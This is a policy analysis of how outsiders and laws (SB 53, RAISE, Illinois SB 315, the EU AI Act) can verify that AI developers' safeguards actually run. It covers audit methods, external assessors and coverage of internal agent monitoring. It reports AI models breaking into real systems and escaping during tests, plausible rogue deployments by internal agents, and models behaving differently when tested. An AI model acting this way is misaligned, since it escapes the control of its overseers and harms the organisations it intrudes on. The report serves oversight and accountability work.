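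A good result also doesn't guarantee that the safeguard will still be running next month, after engineers have changed settings, retrained filters or replaced the model. OpenAI repeats old jailbreaks against new models to catch some of these regressions. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. Astra's scores describe the model that OpenAI released in September, but by mid-November the company had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

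## How outsiders can verify that safeguards exist

Because a test score can soon be out of date, one strict approach is to count a safeguard only once its developer has shown that it is running. A developer that publishes a risk tier and names a classifier would then get no credit for the classifier until someone outside the company has seen evidence that it is running.

### Should an unproven safeguard count for nothing?

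The strict rule overestimates risk. Suppose a safeguard would cut the expected yearly loss from $1 million to $280,000, and a well-informed outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that it is running as described. The outsider's best estimate of the remaining loss is 0.8 × $280,000 + 0.2 × $1 million, or $424,000, while the strict rule gives $1 million.

The rule that unproven safeguards earn no credit makes more sense as a burden of proof on the developer. A developer can find out whether its classifier is running far more easily than anyone else can, and the rule gives it a stronger reason to check. Honesty is not enough, because a developer may not know that a safeguard is missing, as when Anthropic's own staff did not notice the eleven-month gap on the company's human feedback platforms.

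Developers reply that they have to keep some of the evidence secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an external assessor, who can read confidential material and publish only conclusions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

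The public then has to trust the assessor. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster. This argument is much stronger for research methods than for safeguards, because a rival can't train a better model by learning that a classifier ran on all of Anthropic's products last month.

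Another objection is that publishing the evidence could help attackers. A list of unprotected routes to a model certainly would, and details of what a classifier looks for might. But an assessor can leave out those details or delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic disclosed its own gap four months after closing it. If an assessor reports that all 50 routes to a model passed a test, an attacker learns almost nothing. A report that 49 passed could prompt attackers to look for the other one, so the developer should repair it first. The assessor can then publish both the failure and the date of the repair.

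Some kinds of evidence are much harder to gather than others. Sending a test message to a model takes almost no effort, but reading a company's internal records takes outsiders months and a lot of help from its staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed. Assessors therefore have to rank their own work too, and they can reduce the problem by starting with quick tests that would settle whether a safeguard is running before they spend months on its finer points.

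### From policy text to continuous access

An assessor can collect evidence of very different strength. Anthropic's gap is a useful test of each kind, because the facts are now public.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it could have revealed about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The published policy | What the developer promised | Nothing |
| Staff interviews | What staff believe and who is responsible | Probably nothing, since staff had not noticed it |
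| Inspection of settings | How engineers have configured the safeguard | The exemption, if the assessor looked at the right setting |
| Sampled logs | What the safeguard did with past traffic | Nothing from the log of warnings, but a record of all traffic could have exposed it |
| Independent probes of the live system | Whether the safeguard works on the tested routes that day | The gap, if a probe came from a vendor's account |
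| Continuous access | Whether the safeguard keeps running as products change | The gap, if someone thought to check the platforms |

The order is only a rough guide to strength. A probe through Anthropic's public website would have missed the problem, while an engineer could have found it by reading one line of the right settings. Interviews are weak evidence that a safeguard is running, but they can help an assessor decide where to look, since an employee may remember an exemption that nobody wrote down.

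METR has worked with most of these kinds of evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with employees. In October 2026, an exercise at OpenAI gave METR deeper access to the company's systems. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. This is a rare outside estimate of a safeguard's coverage, but the true coverage could have been lower because the monitor may not have read all the traffic that qualified.

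### What auditors mean by operating effectiveness

Financial auditors have long distinguished between how well a control is designed and whether people operate it. In the United States, accountants offer technology companies two kinds of report on their security controls. For a Type 1 report, they judge whether the company has suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year.

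An auditor assessing the design of a blocking classifier could ask whether it sits between the user and the model, whether it covers the right subjects, and what happens when it finds something dangerous. One blocked request might be enough to show that it works as described. The auditor needs evidence from many dates, and from every product on which the developer claims to run the classifier, to assess its operating effectiveness. Under US auditing standards, staff's answers alone are not sufficient evidence, so auditors also watch the control operate, inspect its records, or repeat the work themselves and compare the results.

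The choice of test dates matters when failures are short. If a classifier is off for one month in a year, a test on a single random day has about an 8% chance of falling in that month, while testing every two weeks guarantees at least one test in it. By contrast, Anthropic's gap lasted so long that a test on almost any day would have found it, but only if the test covered the feedback platforms.

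### Testing every route to the model

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier protects all use of its most capable model, but the classifier runs on only 49 of the 50 routes to the model. These routes include chat apps, APIs, cloud companies that resell access, contractors' platforms and the developer's internal tools.

The assessor's first job is to list the routes to the model. The safety team's list is a poor starting point because it will contain only the routes the team already had in mind. Anthropic, for example, did not consider its feedback platforms in its February 2026 risk report. A better list would come from records that other people keep for other reasons, such as lists of the access keys engineers have issued, logs of the programs that have called the model's servers, and bills for using the model.

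The assessor then sends a harmless marker down each route, a phrase that the developer has trained the classifier to treat as dangerous. Antivirus companies have used the same idea for decades with the EICAR test file, a short piece of text that their products detect as if it were a virus. With a marker, the assessor doesn't have to write real questions about weapons or risk getting real answers. The assessor should send it from the kind of account that people on that route ordinarily use, because an account set up for the test may have different settings.

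For every route, the assessor checks whether the system blocked the marker and whether it logged the attempt. If the system blocks attempts without logging them, an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while logging without blocking may alert staff, but only after the attacker has the answer. The system on Anthropic's feedback platforms would have neither blocked the marker nor logged the attempt.

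Testing only some of the routes saves time, but it is better at finding a widespread fault than a single uncovered route. If the assessor picks ten of the 50 routes at random, the chance of including the uncovered one is 10/50, or 20%. In the other 80% of cases, all ten routes would pass and the assessor could truthfully report a perfect score.

| Uncovered routes among the 50 | Chance of finding at least one by testing 10 | By testing 25 | By testing all 50 |
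|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 76% | 100% |
| 5 | 69% | 97% | 100% |

Listing every route an attacker could take and running one quick test on each is more useful than thoroughly testing only ten of them. An attacker needs only one uncovered route, and can then use it repeatedly. An accountant, by contrast, can often tolerate missing one error among 50 invoices, because one wrong invoice rarely matters much.

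Testing all 50 routes won't reveal a 51st that nobody listed. To look for one, the assessor can compare the number of exchanges the model's servers handled with the number the classifier checked. If the servers handled ten million exchanges in a day and the classifier checked 9.9 million, the developer has to account for the other 100,000. Some may come from trusted users with an approved exemption, and there should be a record of who approved it. The 133 million exchanges in Anthropic's gap averaged about 12 million a month, so a monthly comparison would probably have exposed them if Anthropic could separate them from its approved exemptions.

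The marker test can show that a classifier is running, but not that the classifier would recognise a real request from a clever attacker. Engineers might also add a simple rule that catches the marker on a route where the classifier is off. The assessor can guard against this by including some unannounced real questions that the classifier is known to block. Measuring how many new attacks the classifier stops requires the adversarial tests that red teams run.

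Anthropic's search for incidents in its own records shows why the list matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company found the first three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during cyber evaluations. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. To disclose incidents quickly, it used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which Claude also had access.

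Anthropic noticed the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for about seven months. METR's request therefore helped expose a problem before METR had reviewed the transcripts.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search provides much better evidence than the original one, though it would still have missed an incident if the first scan overlooked the signs of internet access or Claude misjudged the transcript.

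### What METR concluded about Anthropic's reports

METR has usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its current models was low, but often for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's safeguards.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, with access to an unredacted copy and other internal material. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests of whether the model behaves as intended, had missed some mild misbehaviour, and METR suspected that there was more. The model might also have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been public for weeks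 without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before a launch doesn't have.

In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, its answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the total, as a "no".

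METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field. Someone who read only that METR agreed would not learn that it found the company's evidence inadequate.

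In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

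In terms of the residual-risk formula, the reviewers thought the inherent risk was small, not that the safeguards removed much of it. Their agreement could therefore lapse when Anthropic trains a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge its account of the monitoring but did not test the monitoring itself.

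Reviewers can also disagree with a company about which tier a model belongs in. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can therefore be right about the present risk but late to recognise that a model belongs in a higher tier.

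METR has also tried to assess several companies at once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

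Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave this exercise without METR disclosing its withdrawal. Readers know that four companies took part to the end, but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing a draft it disliked. A developer's absence from such a report is therefore no evidence about its safeguards.

### The terms on which assessors get access

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. It used neither right, and METR reports making only minor changes after hearing from the company. The review contains criticisms, which suggests that the veto did little harm in this case. But when companies can veto reviews, the published reviews are weaker evidence as a group. Suppose 60 of 100 reviews are favourable and companies block half of the unfavourable ones. The public would see 60 favourable reviews and 20 unfavourable, and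 would conclude that 75% were favourable.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not seeing customer data could make safeguards harder to check, because an assessor may need to follow real traffic to confirm that a classifier scanned it. A marker test avoids this problem because the assessor writes all the messages.

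Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed, so readers have a way to learn that something important is missing. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what assessors could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

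Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its assessors, and METR has the highest. Assessors at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those at the lowest level receive less information, carry out narrow investigations, and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, in which Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its review.

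In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication. A short delay can be useful if an assessor has found an unfixed security flaw that gives access to a model, but a long one could leave customers using the product without knowing about the problem. The assessor should therefore at least report when it finished its work.

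Both companies choose their own assessors. A company could favour reviewers who share its views, even if it never interferes with what they write. Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this for formal external reviews of its risk reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic employees or live with them. The organisation's income and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

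METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, whose client pays for the audit. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that donors fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its assessments. But METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens for using them. METR needs that access for its research, and a company could withdraw it.

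SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these arrangements fall far short of real oversight because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards of independence. Anthropic has compared its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but bank examiners have a legal right to work inside the banks.

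METR has also been open about how its relationships affect its work. In the four-company exercise, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It still published its criticisms of Anthropic's evidence in May and October, which it would probably not have done if it only wanted to please the company. The critics' strongest point is that METR can report that a safeguard isn't running but has no authority to order Anthropic to switch it on or stop selling the model.

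### Reviews of whether a company follows its framework

A risk assessment does not show whether a developer did what it promised. METR could agree that a model is safe because it is weak, even if its developer had broken every commitment in its safety framework. A compliance reviewer would compare the developer's commitments with its actions.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic will hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm, without checking whether a classifier was running, that Anthropic published its risk reports on schedule, obtained the chief executive's approval and sent the reports to the board.

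However, the same policy includes a promise that a reviewer could test more usefully. When Anthropic says in a risk report that a safeguard is in place, its later practice must match the description, or it must record the deviation. Comparing practice with the description is arguably a procedural check, but it requires evidence from the running system. If a reviewer had compared them for the biological classifiers early in 2026 and tested every route, the feedback platforms would have failed the check.

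In a September 2026 essay quoted by SE Gyges, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader version, in which every leading AI company would give outside evaluators continuing access so that they can verify adherence to safety practices and commitments and report incidents. METR has proposed that such work include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In the four-company report, it also called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. Without them, each assessor has to negotiate disclosure with the company it is about to examine.

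Anthropic would prefer that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that, until then, auditors or standards organisations could make these decisions under voluntary arrangements. Some governments have begun to require outside audits by law.

A useful compliance report could be short and reveal very little to an attacker. For each promised safeguard, the reviewer could publish the dates covered, the numbers of routes listed and tested, the number of approved exemptions, and any failures with their repair dates. Readers could then see, for example, that a perfect score covered only ten of 50 routes and therefore meant little.

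Anthropic must currently obtain a full external review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments have to cover the strength of the reasoning and whether the redactions were reasonable.

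The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a review in other cases, but by early December there appeared to be no public sign that it had done so. Anthropic announced this power in its log of policy changes, but the log does not cover the Trust's requests. The policy allows reviews requested by the Trust to be private, so one could have taken place without the public knowing.

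## What the law requires beyond publication

A developer can refuse a voluntary review or change a voluntary promise. Legislators can limit that freedom by requiring the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, reach a set level of safety, or let someone else check. A law can impose one of these duties without the others.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The full text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment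 and the risks of internal use.

SB 53 lets the developer choose its approach. It does not name a safeguard, set a capability threshold, or require more than one tier. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident.

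Once a developer has published a promise, however, it has a legal duty to keep it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a classifier that is off for eleven months would count as one or many. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a single maximum penalty would be 0.01% of that revenue. A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

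SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer has implemented its framework. This is the rule that most directly covers a false claim that a safeguard is running. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic sincerely rated its biological risk "very low" in February 2026, but if anyone challenged that rating, a court would also have to consider whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking the classifiers' coverage.

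Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The list doesn't include missing safeguards, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report its classifier gap as an incident. The gap may still have breached Anthropic's duty to follow its framework, depending on what the company promised in it for contractors' traffic.

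Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. It must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Nobody outside the company has to check any of this. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, which gives the Attorney General one way to learn that a published safeguard has not been implemented. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks audits could return under the next governor.

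### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten matters. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could plausibly ask every developer which products each safeguard covers, but it probably could not set a maximum level of risk, because its powers mainly concern information.

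Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that reduced them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

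Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Developers must register from January 2027. From January 2028, they must also publish and follow a framework and be audited every year.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks. Because that section requires the developer to implement its own framework, the auditor has to ask whether the company kept its promises as well as whether it published them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must cover:

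- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for this work, without redactions, although the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

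Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but how much the auditor verifies will depend on the methods used. The law gives the auditor access to "materials" and requires generally accepted auditing standards. These provisions should rule out relying only on what staff say, but the law does not explicitly require tests of the live system.

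The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. If a developer promised a classifier and ran it everywhere, the auditor could report full compliance even if the classifier stopped only 20% of attacks, unless the framework also promised a level of effectiveness.

California has since begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Two laws signed in September 2026 set rules for registering auditors and keeping them independent, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later, Governor Newsom ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside leading AI companies.

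### Acceptable risk under the EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter that contains the detailed rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta, which must still obey the Act, has not.

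The code connects tiers to residual risk more directly than the American laws do. For each main risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes in general terms which safeguards each tier needs. It must then justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It can proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

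The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer must define its criteria in advance, which stops it from adjusting them to suit a particular release. It can revise its framework later, but it must record how and why.

The assessment must also include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model and for safeguards that someone circumvents or deactivates. Suppose a developer gives the risk from an unprotected model a score of 100 and will accept no more than 10. If its classifier runs on all traffic and stops 95% of the harm, the remaining risk is 5. If the developer instead allows for 5% of traffic bypassing the classifier, and for the classifier stopping only 90% of the harm in the rest, the remaining risk is 14.5 and the developer shouldn't proceed. The code doesn't set the size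 of the margin, so a more optimistic developer could release the same model.

Signatories must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they send an interim report. They must compare the risk with and without safeguards, describe each safeguard they have implemented and its limitations, and explain why it is robust enough against attackers. They must also describe how safeguards differ between versions of the model. For example, Anthropic's contractors were using models without the biological classifiers, though Anthropic couldn't have reported this before it knew about it.

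The AI Office normally receives these reports without redactions and can ask for more detailed documentation. The public gets only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. If a developer learns something that materially undermines its case for a model, it has to update the report, even if nobody has been harmed. The code therefore arguably covers the discovery that a classifier is missing, but SB 53's incident rules do not.

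Signatories also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but the period starts only when they become aware of the model's involvement. OpenAI did not know for a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

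| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Reach a set level of safety | Let someone check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | No | No audit, but an office that can ask for more information |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | A yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act, for developers using the code | A summary, where necessary | Yes | Risk must be acceptable by the developer's own criteria | The AI Office can demand evidence and evaluate models |

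### Does legal force reward vague promises?

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with 50 access routes, and the same blocking classifier. The first promises in its framework to run the classifier on every route, but runs it on only 49. The second promises "appropriate safeguards" and runs it on 25. In California, the Attorney General could penalise the first developer for breaking its framework. The second could argue that it had complied, even though it covered far fewer routes.

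A lawyer might therefore advise the more careful company to replace its promise with the vaguer one. The company could keep the classifier, but outsiders could no longer hold it to full coverage. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the SolarWinds lawsuit, the companies' more specific wording also exposed them to accusations.

It is harder to show that the new laws have made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave reasons other than the law, and several developers had loosened their frameworks before the law applied.

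Supporters of these laws can reply that regulators don't have to accept empty wording. In California, a developer can be penalized for publishing a framework that omits one of the ten required matters. The ban on misleading statements also applies even if the framework is vague, so the developer with 25 covered routes would risk breaking the law if it announced that its classifier protects all its users. New York's requirement for detail gives officials another reason to reject a framework that promises only "appropriate safeguards".

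The reply is stronger in Europe, where the code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess and reduce risk, and signatories accept that this often requires at least state-of-the-art measures. If other leading developers run effective classifiers on all their products, a company that covers only half of its routes would have trouble defending that choice. The AI Office can also ask for the evidence behind the company's claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

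A developer can satisfy the form of the code without much substance. METR (2025) has published a template framework based mainly on the code, with example language and sections on risk acceptance and the effectiveness of safeguards. A template makes missing sections easy to spot, but a company could fill them with borrowed wording, so staff at the AI Office have to judge whether there is substance behind the text. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and paying enough to attract leading technical experts.

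Legislators could reduce the incentive to make vague promises by requiring every developer to report the same facts, such as how many routes there are to each of its models and how many of those routes its classifier covers. The developer in the example would then have to disclose that its classifier covers 25 of 50 routes, whatever it had promised.

### Enforcement so far

No public lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have been brought or imposed as of early December 2026. The Attorney General could be investigating privately, so this is weak evidence that developers have complied. New York's law is not yet in force, and Illinois will not require developers to follow a framework or have an audit for more than a year.

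The AI Office took its first formal step in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

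These requests can lead to an evaluation by the AI Office, but they are not findings of a violation. They do not appear to have led to any fine or corrective order for an AI developer under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt a company more than a fine.

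The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers, including contractors. A worker on Anthropic's feedback platforms who noticed the model answering dangerous questions could report it without going through Anthropic. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer.

In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its coverage is uncertain because the models escaped during testing, and OpenAI never intended to release one of them. The code covers risks during development, but it is voluntary and can't extend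 the Act. If the Act does not cover these incidents, the AI Office may have little power over internal tests, where both companies ran their models with the fewest safeguards.
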